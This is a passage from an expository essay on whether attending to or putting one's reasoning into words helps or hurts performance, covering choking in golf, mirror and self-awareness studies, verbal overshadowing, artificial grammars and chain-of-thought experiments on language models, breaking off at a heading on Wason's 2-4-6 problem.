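Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts normally think about what they are doing, and that this usually helps them. She argues that dancers and athletes would stop improving if they let their skill run automatically. She also doubts that the laboratory experiments test ordinary expert attention. A golfer told to monitor one part of her swing is doing an unfamiliar task, and might putt worse for that reason alone.

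On this view, choking needs another explanation. The Brains Blog's *Choking Under Pressure* describes the main rival to explicit monitoring, distraction theory. According to this theory, an anxious golfer chokes because she thinks too little about her golf. Worrying about failing and about what people will think of her takes up the attention she needs to plan the putt.

Toner and Moran (2011) give Montero some support. They asked expert golfers to consciously adjust a flaw in their technique, and the golfers putted no worse. These golfers chose what to attend to, whereas Beilock's were told. But when Toner and Moran asked 18 experts what they had been thinking about while putting normally, the golfers reported only 39 thoughts in all, of which the most common was to look at the target.

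Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* (2016), thought that such reports miss most of the thinking. They also objected to how Beilock and Carr had measured memory. Beilock and Carr asked people to describe a putt well enough for a friend to copy it, which invites them to explain putting instead of reporting what went through their minds. People also wrote their answers afterwards, when they might have forgotten. Arsal and colleagues had golfers think aloud while they putted, and compared 26 good golfers (average handicap about 4) with 26 weaker ones (about 23). Each golfer took 40 putts, from one metre or two, and moved to a new spot after every second putt.

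When thinking aloud, the good golfers voiced about six thoughts per putt about the task and the weaker golfers about four, the opposite of what we would expect if skill meant thinking less. The good golfers also said more about long putts than short ones, and more about the first putt from a new spot than the second. They voiced about 1.5 thoughts per putt about distance, direction and how hard to hit the ball, compared with about 0.7 for the weaker golfers. Both groups voiced less than one thought per putt about their own movements, with no significant difference between them. Thinking aloud slowed the golfers down but didn't make them miss more.

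This is good evidence that experts think about putting, but weaker evidence against Carr's theory. Arsal and colleagues recorded everything from the moment a golfer picked up the ball, a period of about twenty seconds, and the stroke itself takes about one. A golfer may plan the putt with care and then hit it without thinking about her arms, as Carr would expect. The experiment also didn't test whether attending to the stroke causes choking, because nobody told the golfers to attend to their elbows.

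The philosopher Wayne Christensen and two colleagues suggest a division of labour between habit and attention that could reconcile the two sides. An experienced driver leaves braking and steering mostly to habit, because they are much the same every time, and uses her attention for the traffic, which is always different. If Christensen and his colleagues are right, it is useful to ask which parts of a task stay the same.

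Daniel Gucciardi and James Dimmock had 20 experienced golfers putt while concentrating on three words for parts of their technique, such as "arms" and "head", three irrelevant words, such as colours, or one word that summed up the whole stroke, such as "smooth". They then repeated the test with cash prizes, as The Psychologist reported. The golfers got worse under pressure only when they were thinking about the parts of their technique. This is hard to explain if choking is only a matter of distraction, because the irrelevant words should then have hurt their putting too.

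### From putting to reasoning

The argument from skill, set out at the beginning, assumes that attending to the steps of a skill disrupts it, in reasoning as much as in running. For movements, a narrow form of this claim has held up fairly well. Practised people tend to do worse when they attend to a part of a quick movement they normally ignore, particularly if they have never practised attending to it. The broader claim that experts do best when they don't think has not held up, since good golfers think a lot about the putt.

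The narrow claim doesn't carry over easily to reasoning, because someone working through an argument can stop at any line for as long as she likes, while a golfer can't stop halfway through a stroke to check her wrists. Of the tasks Beilock and Carr tried, alphabet arithmetic was the closest to intellectual work, and pressure didn't disrupt it.

Pressure can also disrupt harder mental work, but apparently for a different reason. Beilock's doctoral dissertation, *When Performance Fails* (2003), compared putting with a kind of arithmetic in which people judge, for instance, whether 51 minus 19 divides exactly by 4. Pressure hurt people on the difficult problems that they hadn't practised. These problems require people to hold intermediate results in mind, and worry seems to take up the memory they need for this, as distraction theory predicts. They are losing track of the steps rather than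 attending to them too closely, so a written procedure that kept the intermediate results on paper ought to help.

Some thinking may be more like putting, however. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) taught people to sort patterns into two categories. Sometimes the categories followed a simple rule that people could put into words, and sometimes they depended on a combination of features that people could learn only by feel. Offering a reward made people worse at sorting by rule, presumably by distracting them, while filming them made them worse at sorting by feel, presumably because it made them attend to how they were doing it. A doctor who sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill is probably also sorting by feel, as Millikan probably was when he decided that a drop looked wrong. If the argument from skill applies anywhere in science, it should apply to judgments like these.

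## Mirrors, cameras and audiences: experiments on self-consciousness

Beilock and Carr put a camera in front of their golfers because psychologists already believed that cameras make people attend to themselves. The theory comes from *A Theory of Objective Self Awareness* (1972), by the American psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund. They held that people can switch quickly between attending to the world and attending to themselves, but can't do both at once. A mirror, a camera or a recording of one's own voice turns attention towards oneself. People in that state compare their behaviour with how they think they should behave. They usually find that they fall short, which is unpleasant, so they either try to do better or get away from the mirror, camera or recording.

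If this is right, attention to oneself can disrupt a skill, but it can also help people follow a method. The argument from criticism depends on people following the methods they learn, and often they don't. Someone who knows he should look for evidence against his own theory may not bother until something makes him notice that he hasn't.

### Cheating in front of a mirror

Ed Diener and Mark Wallbom tested the theory in 1976 by giving students anagrams, which they described as an intelligence test. They told each student to stop when a bell rang, then left the room. According to Ross et al. (2011), 71% of the students without a mirror in front of them cheated, compared with 7% of those with one.

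Narita and Ishii (2020) explain in *My Voice Capturing My Attention to Myself* that the students who faced the mirror also heard a recording of their own voice, while the others heard somebody else's, so the groups differed in more than the mirror. The groups may also have been tiny, since 10 cheats out of 14 and 1 out of 14 would give these percentages. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap even in groups of 14, but small published experiments tend to exaggerate effects.

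Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a field experiment in which Diener and three colleagues tested the idea on trick-or-treaters. They told the children to take one sweet each and left them alone with the bowl. Children who could see themselves in a mirror took extra sweets about half as often as the others, which is a more believable effect than a tenfold drop.

Later results are mixed. In 2008 Steven Heine and colleagues found that a mirror reduced cheating among North Americans but not among Japanese people, who behaved as if they were always in front of one. They attributed this to Japanese people's habit of thinking about how others see them. Narita and Ishii later gave 98 Japanese students two minutes to solve number puzzles and let them pay themselves from an envelope of coins for each correct answer, with nobody checking. The mirror again made no difference. In two studies, students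 who heard their own voice took somewhat fewer unearned coins.

In *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention*, Onishi and Kanakogi (2026) gave five-year-olds a test while a supervisor watched by video call but could not see the answer sheet beside the child. Children who saw live pictures of themselves peeked less than children who saw a cartoon figure copying their movements after a delay. But each group had only 37 children, the overall test was only marginally significant, and the study was not preregistered. *The Mirror Effect* reports a larger, preregistered experiment on a different claim, that mirrors bring words about suicide to mind. It found no evidence for this among 150 people.

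The mirror probably does make some people more honest, though by much less than the drop from 71% to 7% suggests. It should help most when the standard is explicit, because the comparison Duval and Wicklund described requires a definite standard. A student told only to "work fairly" could more easily persuade himself that he had complied than one told to stop writing at the bell. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared a definite standard with a vague one.

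The theory also doesn't specify which standard people will compare themselves with. In front of a mirror, Millikan might have judged himself by whether he reported all his drops, or by whether he got a clean value for the electron's charge. The second standard would have encouraged him to leave out more drops.

People can also lower the standard instead of living up to it. In Narita and Ishii's study, students who had heard their own voices rated fairness as less important to their moral judgments (3.09 on average) than students who had neither heard their voices nor seen themselves in a mirror (3.48). A private standard is easier to lower than one that other people have read.

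Reminding people of a standard without turning their attention to themselves doesn't seem to be enough to make them follow it. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a set of puzzles than people who had recalled ten books. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* lists a replication in 19 laboratories with 4,674 people. Those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

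### Baumeister's roll-up game

Roy Baumeister, an American social psychologist, argued in 1984 that the same attention to oneself impairs skilled movement. He reported six experiments, several of which used a game called roll-up. The player holds two rods and moves them apart so that a ball rolls up a slope between them. The player scores more points the further the ball rolls before it drops.

Baumeister told some players to attend to their hands and others to attend to the ball. In *The Role of Situational and Dispositional Factors on Sub-Optimal Performance*, Walker (2002) reports that the first group did significantly worse. In another experiment, Baumeister created pressure with a rival who was secretly working for him. The participant practised for five minutes and then heard the rival's scores, which were either 11 and 13 points above the participant's last practice score or 7 and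 9 points below it. A control group had no rival.

Participants had also filled in a questionnaire about how much they usually think about themselves. Without a rival, the less self-conscious people played better. Against a rival who was far ahead, the less self-conscious people's scores fell sharply, while those of habitually self-conscious people hardly changed. Baumeister suggested that this was because self-conscious people are used to performing while they watch themselves. The results for the golfers who practised in front of a camera and then didn't choke are consistent with this explanation.

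Other researchers have not found what Baumeister found. Walker had 125 students putt, and neither pressure nor their usual level of self-consciousness affected how well they did. *Self-consciousness and trait anxiety as predictors of choking in sport* (2004) reports the opposite, that self-conscious athletes choked more. It suggests that the results may conflict because the studies differed in the tasks, the skill of the participants and the kind of pressure. Baumeister's participants had practised for only five minutes, so they probably had no automatic skill to disrupt. Beilock and Carr's golfers putted better under pressure when they were that new to the task.

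Baumeister ran another experiment in an arcade. The experimenter waited until a player reached a good score, offered him a free game, and stood watching while he tried for the highest score he could get. The players did worse in the free game.

They might have done worse anyway, because a score in an arcade game depends partly on luck, and people who have just scored well have, on average, just been lucky. Kimble and Rezabek (1992), in *Playing Games Before an Audience*, repeated the experiment with 46 players of two games. In pinball, the scores of players who had done well in the first game fell from 7.7 to 6.5 million points when the experimenter watched, while the scores of those who had done badly rose from 2.1 to 2.7 million. Kimble and Rezabek thought that the good players had choked, but luck alone would produce this pattern.

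The Tetris results are better evidence, because both stronger and weaker players scored lower when watched, by about 13% overall. But everyone played the watched game second, so some may just have been getting tired.

The Psychologist reports a cleaner test, in which 36 students threw balls at a target. Researchers then asked half of them to spend a minute thinking about their strengths and weaknesses as throwers. Those students threw worse afterwards, while the others, who had only waited, threw as well as before. Nobody had mentioned their arms or hands, so thinking about themselves as throwers seems to have been enough to make them worse. But the groups were small, with about 18 students each.

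### Sorting by rule and sorting by feel

DeCaro and colleagues applied these ideas to thought in their sorting experiments. They used 16 pictures, each a yellow or blue square that contained one or two symbols. The symbols were circles or squares, and red or green. A picture appeared on a screen, the student guessed whether it belonged to category A or B, and the computer showed whether the guess was right. This continued until the student got eight right in a row or had made 200 guesses.

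Sometimes the categories followed a simple rule, such as "red symbols are A and green symbols are B". People learn these categories by testing guesses. They try "circles are A", find that it fails, and try something else. They have to remember their current guess and the ones that failed, which uses working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds.

At other times three of the four features counted. Suppose red, circle and two symbols are each worth +1, and green, square and one symbol are each worth -1. If the total is above zero, the picture is an A. Two green circles score -1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so they are an A. One green circle scores -1 + 1 - 1 = -1, so it is a B. The background colour makes no difference. People find it very hard to work out this rule in words as they see one picture after another, but after enough pictures they begin to feel which ones are As. Psychologists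 call this information integration.

In the first experiment, 103 students learned both kinds of category, then learned two more while doing something else. Some had to watch for the letter S between pictures. Others had to think about how they were going to sort each picture and rate their confidence before answering. The distraction of watching for the letter slowed learning by rule from a typical 17 pictures to 25, but had no significant effect on learning by feel. Thinking about each decision slowed learning by feel from 35 pictures to 51, and made no difference to learning by rule.

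The second experiment, with 130 students, replaced the extra tasks with pressure. One group could win $10 by improving by 20%, under the same partner scheme as Beilock and Carr's golfers. The experimenter filmed another group, stood behind the camera, and said that students and professors would watch the film. Both groups reported about the same amount of pressure. DeCaro and colleagues give average logarithms, which convert to these typical numbers of pictures:

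| Group | By rule, before | By rule, after | By feel, before | By feel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 16 | 17 | 45 | 48 |
| Money at stake | 17 | 25 | 46 | 35 |
| On camera | 20 | 21 | 39 | 59 |

Money had the same effect as watching for the letter S, and the camera had the same effect as thinking about each decision.

The third experiment combined each harmful kind of pressure with each of the extra tasks. Fifteen students looked for rules with money at stake. They were significantly slower than before when they also had to watch for the letter S, but not when they had to think about each decision. Twenty-two students learned by feel on camera. Thinking about each decision slowed them from 38 pictures to 66, but they were no slower than before when they watched for the letter S, needing 37. So attention to one's own steps may help a reasoner who is following rules and worrying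 about the result. The groups were small, though, and nobody did the task under pressure without an extra task, so the experiment can't show how much either task helped.

In the last experiment, students pressed keys as squares appeared on a screen. Nobody told them that the positions followed a repeating sequence of 12, but they got faster at it with practice. In a final test, students on camera were about 5% faster on the sequence than on random positions, compared with about 10% for students with money at stake and for students under no pressure. The overall difference between the three groups was only marginally significant.

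### How strong the evidence is

The pattern across the four experiments is consistent, but each result is less secure than it looks. In the second experiment, DeCaro and colleagues mostly compared each group with its own earlier performance, but their published averages can also be used to compare the filmed group with the group under no pressure. When learning by feel, the filmed group slowed down more, but the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large about one time in six. The difference between the filmed group and the group offered money is much clearer, partly because people who were learning by feel got faster when they had money at stake.

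They also excluded anyone who had failed to learn the first categories or who said afterwards that doing well had not mattered much to them. The pressure may have changed what people said about how much doing well mattered.

Another difficulty is that people could pass the test for learning by feel without sorting by feel. In the example above, "red is A" is right for 12 of the 16 pictures. Somebody who stuck to that rule would take about 36 pictures on average to get eight right in a row, which is about as long as many of the students took.

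DeCaro and colleagues knew about this problem and tried to infer from the answers how each person was sorting. They concluded that people on camera used simple wrong rules more often and learned more slowly as a result. But when a student finished early, the researchers counted every picture the student never saw as correct use of the full pattern. Fast learners therefore appeared to use the right strategy partly because they were fast. The explanation may still be correct, but this analysis adds little support for it.

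Arthur Markman, Todd Maddox and Darrell Worthy had already found in 2006 that a cash incentive harmed learning by rule and helped learning by feel. *What is pressure?* (Worthy, Markman and Maddox, 2009) found this again when people earned points for correct answers. When people lost points instead, and lost fewer for correct answers, the pattern reversed and pressure helped with rules. So even this half of the result depends on how the experimenter frames the reward.

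The idea that money distracts people while cameras make them monitor themselves may also be too simple. Henderson, Kavussanu and colleagues (2024), in *Some pressures are more equal than others*, had 81 beginners putt under eight separate kinds of pressure. Filming them made them think more about their movements, as DeCaro and colleagues would expect, but so did giving them a target to beat or a team to play for. The beginners putted better with a target or a team, and about as well as usual when filmed.

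### Mental arithmetic and the prediction for reasoning

In Beilock's arithmetic experiments, which are closer to ordinary reasoning, pressure did the same kind of harm as the money did. It hurt people's performance on hard problems, but not on single-digit problems, which leave little to remember, or on problems they had already seen 50 times. Beilock and Carr later found that performance fell most under pressure among the people with the most working memory, probably because they had been relying on that memory for the hard problems.

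Beilock's pressure usually combined money with an audience, so their effects on arithmetic can't be separated. But the audience is unlikely to have hurt performance by making people attend to the steps, because people learned subtraction in words and do it by attending to the steps.

Together with the sorting experiments, this suggests that attention to one's own reasoning should do harm when the reasoning depends on patterns the reasoner can't state, and little or no harm when it follows rules he can state. The doctor who sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill might do worse if asked to notice how she was deciding, and the argument from skill would then be right about her. But it would be wrong about the student who checked a proof against a list of rules, who should be able to watch herself do it without harm.

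The prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. DeCaro and colleagues studied people who spent a few minutes learning to sort coloured shapes, whereas a doctor has been seeing patients for years. Results from golf suggest that the harm might be greater for experienced people, but nobody in the sorting experiments had comparable experience.

It also matters why the reasoner can't state the pattern. DeCaro's students learned theirs by feel and couldn't state it because they hadn't discovered the rule, which fits into one sentence: a picture is an A if it has at least two of the three features red, circle and two symbols. Someone told the rule at the start wouldn't need to go by feel, and a camera might not bother him. An experimenter could test this by telling half of the students the rule and then filming everybody. If the camera slowed only the students who hadn't heard the rule, the useful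 advice would be to learn the rule, not to stop thinking about what they were doing.

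## Jam, faces and artificial grammars: experiments on putting one's reasons into words

DeCaro and colleagues made some students think about how they were sorting each picture, but did not require them to put those thoughts into words. An explicit method has to be in words, and other psychologists have tested whether putting a judgment into words changes it.

### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. Trained tasters had already ranked 45 jams. According to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, the five came from 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th place. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university.

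The students who had analysed the jams agreed less with the tasters. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives the correlation between the students' and tasters' rankings as 0.55 for students who had written about something else and 0.11 for those who had written about the jams. With five jams, a student who agreed with the tasters except for swapping the second-best and fourth-best would score 0.6, and one who swapped only the best and fourth-best would score 0.1.

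Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain the result with the example of someone who sees a Monet and likes it at once. If she has to say why, the easiest things to put into words may be that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. She may then decide that she doesn't like it much after all. On this account, people often weigh the features of a thing fairly well without knowing how they do it, but having to give reasons makes them put too much weight on whatever is easy to say.

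In a second study, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students which courses they wanted to take. Some students analysed their reasons, and others had to consider every feature of every course, which is close to following a checklist. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, measured by the ratings that students had given the courses, than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that the checklist had made the courses look more alike.

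Newell and Shanks point out that most students in the jam study tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. They may have forgotten how the first ones tasted and written down whatever they could still remember. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the tasters, but there were only five such students.

Students also have no obvious reason to like the jams that professional tasters like. Wilson and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and looked for a standard that didn't depend on experts. They showed 43 women five posters: two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching. Ninety-five percent of the women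 who had not given reasons took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had.

About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter telephoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues think these women's original taste had returned and they regretted their choice. But even among the women who took a painting, those who had given reasons seemed less satisfied than those who hadn't. Regret at having chosen a cat poster can't explain that difference, though the groups were too small for it to be strong evidence.

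Wilson and two colleagues had earlier found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while people who knew a lot did not. In golf the pattern was the opposite, with attention to the stroke hurting experienced players and helping beginners. The student tasting jam goes wrong because she has few words for her preference and falls back on those, not because attention disrupts a practised skill. The trained tasters presumably had many more words, since much of their training is learning to describe flavours. The students who gave reasons therefore fell short of a standard set by people who are good at giving reasons.

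### Choosing a car while doing a puzzle

Wilson and Schooler concluded only that it is sometimes worth making a choice without examining it. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people make complicated decisions better if they stop thinking about them and leave them to an unconscious process.

In a typical experiment of his, people see 48 statements one at a time, twelve about each of four made-up cars. One group then thinks about the cars for a few minutes while another does a puzzle. Everyone then picks a car, and the best car is the one with the most good features. In a study published in *Science* in 2006, 60% of the people who did the puzzle picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the cars, which is no better than guessing among four.

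Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, suspected that results like this were due to chance. Each person makes only one choice, so a few lucky picks in a small group can look like an effect. In a 2008 review of 17 experiments, the five that found a significant advantage for distraction had the smallest groups. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues replied to that review in 2011 with a larger one, in which the average advantage for distraction was 0.22 standard deviations. They also found that the advantage was larger under certain conditions, for instance when the puzzle was a word search rather than a set of anagrams.

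Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore ran the experiment under all the conditions thought to favour distraction. Their 399 students each made one choice after thinking and one after a word search. Distraction gave no advantage, and Newell and Shanks report that about 60% of the students picked the best option on average with either method. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues combined the earlier studies, they found that only the small ones had reported an advantage.

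This leaves little reason to believe in the unconscious process, but it doesn't show that thinking helped. The thinkers had to work from memory after seeing 48 statements for two and a half seconds each, which is not how people normally choose a car. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin gave the chemist Joseph Priestley a method for hard decisions that relies much less on memory. Priestley was to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and add to them over three or four days, so that in the end "the whole lies before me". None of these experiments gave people a sheet of paper, so they are weak evidence against a method like Franklin's.

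### Describing a robber

Faces are probably harder to put into words than jam. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Half of them then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the others listed American states and their capitals. The people who had described the robber were less likely to pick him out of a set of eight photographs, by 25 percentage points in one study and 22 in another. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. A witness who relies on a description such as "thin face, dark hair", which fits many people, may lose the use of a more specific visual memory.

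Psychologists doubted that the effect was as large as this, and Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in laboratories in ten countries. Every laboratory used Schooler's original film and recorded its plan in advance. At first the instructions put the tasks in the wrong order. They told people to describe the robber straight after the film and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, when the first study of 1990 had put the delay before the description. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 of the 31 laboratories then ran the experiment again in the right order. By luck, the mistake provided a good test of whether timing matters:

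| When people described the robber | Loss in 1990 | Loss in the replication | Margin of error | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film, well before the photographs | 22 points | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 | 31 |
| 20 minutes after the film, just before the photographs | 25 points | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 | 22 |

So the effect is real, and it is large with the second timing. In the first version, no single laboratory could rule out that describing the robber made no difference, so someone who only counted successes would have concluded that the replication failed. One experimenter would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of four points. Schooler (2014) commented that he could not lose, because he had argued both for verbal overshadowing and for the idea that psychological effects tend to shrink as experiments are repeated,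 so any outcome would support one of the two.

Describing a face may make people more cautious rather than damage their memory of it. Among the people who chose wrongly, those who had described the robber were more likely to say that he was not there, while the others were more likely to pick an innocent man. Caution always lowered scores because the robber was in every set of photographs, but it would have been the right policy in a set without him.

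The limits of verbal overshadowing matter more to the question of whether explicit method helps reasoning. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler did not find the effect for things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken sentence. Schooler and two colleagues then tested it on puzzles. People who tried to put their thinking into words did worse on insight problems, which depend on suddenly seeing the situation in a new way, such as turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. Talking did not hurt performance on logical problems, which people could work through in steps. Checking a proof is much more like solving a logical problem than an insight problem.

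### Letter strings made by a hidden rule

Some patterns are hard to describe even though an exact description exists. The American psychologist Arthur Reber made such patterns with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. A grammar works like a small building with a letter on every door. Someone walks from the entrance to the exit and writes down the letter on each door they go through.

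Suppose the entrance hall has a door T to the red room and a door V to the blue room. The red room has a door P back into the red room and a door X to the blue room. The blue room has a door V to the red room and a door S to the exit. Walks through this building produce strings such as TXS, TPPXS, VVXS and TXVPXS. They never produce TPS, because the red room has no door S.

In the usual experiment, people study strings like these without seeing the rules that generated them, then judge which new strings follow the same rules. They do better than chance but can't say how they know. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* and report that some studies have found that people do worse when told to look for the rules, while others have not. In 1993 Marte Fallshore and Schooler found that people who had to put their thinking into words judged the strings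 less accurately.

The building shows how this could happen. A person who is looking for rules may notice that, in the four examples she has seen, P appears only in strings that begin with T. If she takes this coincidence for a rule, she will wrongly reject VVPXS. Somebody who has merely got used to the look of the strings would probably accept it, because she has seen each neighbouring pair of letters before (VV, VP, PX and XS). She would reject TPS because she has never seen P next to S.

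However, anyone who is given the grammar's rules can check any string without error by following them. The same is true of the pattern that DeCaro's students had to learn by feel. The grammar experiments are therefore evidence that looking for a rule can do harm when the right one is too complicated to find in the time available, not that following the right rule does harm.

### Explaining cases that have no explanation

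Looking for a general rule often works. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo found that people who have to explain what they observe are better at discovering broad, simple patterns than people who only observe. In a 2013 study with Bob Rehder, they also identified conditions under which explaining does harm.

People went through a list of vehicles until they could put every one in the correct group out of two. Suppose the list has ten vehicles, and eight follow the rule that vehicles with thick tyres belong to group A. The other two are arbitrary exceptions. Each vehicle also has a unique feature, such as its number plate, so a learner can always memorise the list. People who had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its group learned more slowly and made more mistakes, because they kept trying to make a general rule work.

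The task is a little unfair to explainers, because the exceptions in these experiments were all arbitrary. Some exceptions do have a reason. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier found Neptune because he insisted that something had to explain it. Nobody can tell beforehand whether an exception has an explanation, so a person who always looks for one will waste time on the exceptions that don't.

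### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

All the people who did worse in these experiments had to produce reasons, descriptions or rules, not just report what was in their minds. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, one of the researchers who had golfers think aloud while they putted, has long argued that this extra demand explains the worse performance.

Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". She would have had these numbers in mind anyway, so she only has to say them. If she must also explain why she splits 17 into 10 and 7, she has to think of something new, which may change how she does the rest of the calculation.

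Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud made no detectable difference to how well people did, but having to explain or describe their thinking improved their performance on average. Both tended to make people slower.

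People can put their reasoning into words without thinking any worse. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from skill, which holds that describing one's steps makes people reason worse. It is also useful to anyone who wants a record of reasoning for somebody else to check, though the record will be incomplete because people can only report what they are aware of.

The average improvement from explaining is consistent with the jam study. Sieck (1999), who studied how people justify their judgments, notes that explaining draws people's attention to certain aspects of a problem. People do better if those aspects are the relevant ones, as they usually are in a puzzle whose answer follows from stated facts. With the taste of jam, explaining may just draw attention to whichever aspects people have words for.

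### Written reasoning in language models

An experimenter can stop a person from speaking but not from talking silently to herself. This is easier to control in a language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting what comes next, because the experimenter can tell it to answer immediately or to write out its reasoning first. Researchers call this written reasoning chain-of-thought, and it usually helps models with mathematics and logic.

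Liu and colleagues asked whether it hurts models on the tasks where putting thoughts into words hurts people. They enlarged six experiments from psychology and gave them to several models. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024:

| Task | Answering immediately | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging letter strings from a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
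| Recognising a face among similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning a list of vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how far a cup can tilt before water reaches the rim | 38% | 40% |
| Picking the best of four apartments, when it was clearly best | 80% | 87% |

Written reasoning clearly lowered accuracy on the first three tasks. In the grammar task, models saw 15 strings from a grammar and judged whether a new one belonged to it, so guessing would have scored 50%. Most models lost accuracy, usually by less than ten points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost none. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested on faces scored lower after written reasoning, though one of the drops was not statistically significant. On the vehicle task, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by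 following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions.

Written reasoning did not consistently hurt models' performance on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for each. People become worse at noticing a contradiction when they have to explain how both statements could be true, but the people in that experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have learned from a great deal of text about it. With the cups, people do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words, but a model has probably never learned to imagine it, so it has no better method to give up. With the apartments, which come from Dijksterhuis's research, people had to remember all the statements, while a model can look back at them, as Franklin could with his sheet of paper. Written reasoning mostly helped on this task.

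These explanations are plausible, and Liu and colleagues give them as reasons why they had expected less harm on these three tasks. But they admit that they may instead have removed the effect by changing the tasks to suit models. They also checked whether psychology had helped them find cases where written reasoning does harm. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning, and no sample had an average loss as large as that of the 50 results from their six tasks. Those 50 results are not independent, since they come from only six tasks, but the check still suggests that the choice of tasks was better than chance.

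If Liu and colleagues are right, written reasoning does harm when a task is poorly suited to words. A face has details that language can't capture, and a list with arbitrary exceptions has no general rule to state. In a follow-up experiment, they told the models to match the vehicles' number plates, and written reasoning no longer did any harm. Words had been good enough for this task, but the models had been reasoning about the wrong feature. A similar hint on the grammars helped a little, but the models still did much worse with written reasoning than when they answered immediately.

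Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. Newer models often learn during training to reason at length before they answer. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still lists overthinking (redundant reasoning that makes the answer worse) among the known failures of such models. Several groups have compared newer models with and without long reasoning, but on other tasks.

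*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 questions that are easy for people, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. Long reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. It lowered scores in a few categories, by as much as 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics questions. But each category has only five questions, and 300 answers per model means three attempts at each, so the 26.7-point fall is four answers out of fifteen. The overall gain is therefore better evidence than the losses.

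Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave models stories in which they had to work out what one character thinks that another character thinks, and so on, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 when set to reason briefly and 0.693 when set to reason at length. Reasoning at length may have led models into mistakes, or some of them may have run out of room before they reached an answer. Gong and colleagues limited most answers to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and the errors of another model, DeepSeek-R1, were concentrated at exactly that length. When they stopped a smaller model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, which would fit either explanation.

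The most recent of these tests is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that putting reasoning into words does harm only when words suit the task badly. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions about strings of letters, such as whether a string is a palindrome (reads the same backwards). The palindrome rule is exact, fits into one sentence and can be applied letter by letter. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.6%, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Part of the explanation may be that these models read text as tokens, which in this test averaged about three letters each in English. A model that spells out a word has to reconstruct letters it never saw separately, and it can make a mistake at each one. Putting reasoning into words can therefore do harm even when the rule is easy to state, if the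 reasoner has trouble carrying out the steps.

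## The 2-4-6 problem: experiments on teaching people to test hypotheses

In the experiments with letter strings, people who looked for a rule could settle on a wrong one that fitted every string they had seen. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, by the psychologist Peter Wason (1960), described a number puzzle in which most people make the same mistake. Solving it involves guesses, tests and results, as research does, so psychologists have used it to study whether people test their ideas better after being told how.

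### Wason's puzzle

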